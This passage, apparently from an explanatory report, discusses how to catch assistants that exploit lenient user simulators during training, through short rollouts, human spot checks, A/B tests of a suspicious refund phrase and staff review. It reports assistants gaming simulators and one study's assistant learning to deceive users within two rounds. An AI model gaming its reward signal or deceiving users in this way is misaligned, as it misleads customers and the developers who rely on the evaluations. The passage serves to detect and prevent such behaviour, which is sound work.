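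**Short rollouts from real prefixes** limit the errors that build up over a conversation, but they do little about a simulator that is too easily satisfied from the start, because the assistant may need only one exchange to exploit it. The refund phrase works immediately, Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to deceive users within two rounds, and Baldo and colleagues' four-reply rollouts began with real conversations.

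Spot checks with people can reveal faults that all the simulators share, but a small random sample can miss rare ones. If an assistant manipulates only 2% of users, a check with 50 people has a 36% chance of including none of them. Including at least one with 95% probability takes 149 people, and the developer still has to notice what may be the only bad conversation. A more efficient approach is to find suspicious phrases with the simulator and test only those on people. For the refund phrase, the shop could give 50 participants the reply that contains it and another 50 the same reply without it, then compare how many in each group object again.

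People can also check the simulator directly. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, annotators compared plans with the actions the simulator had recorded for them, and accepted the simulator's reading in 79 of 92 judgements. The shop could similarly show its customer-service staff the conversation up to the assistant's phrase and ask whether a customer would plausibly stop there. Their answers would be less reliable than customers' own behaviour, but staff who handle complaints every day would probably recognise a customer who gives up too easily. Where a test with real users could cause harm, as with the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' study, such a review may be the only human check available.
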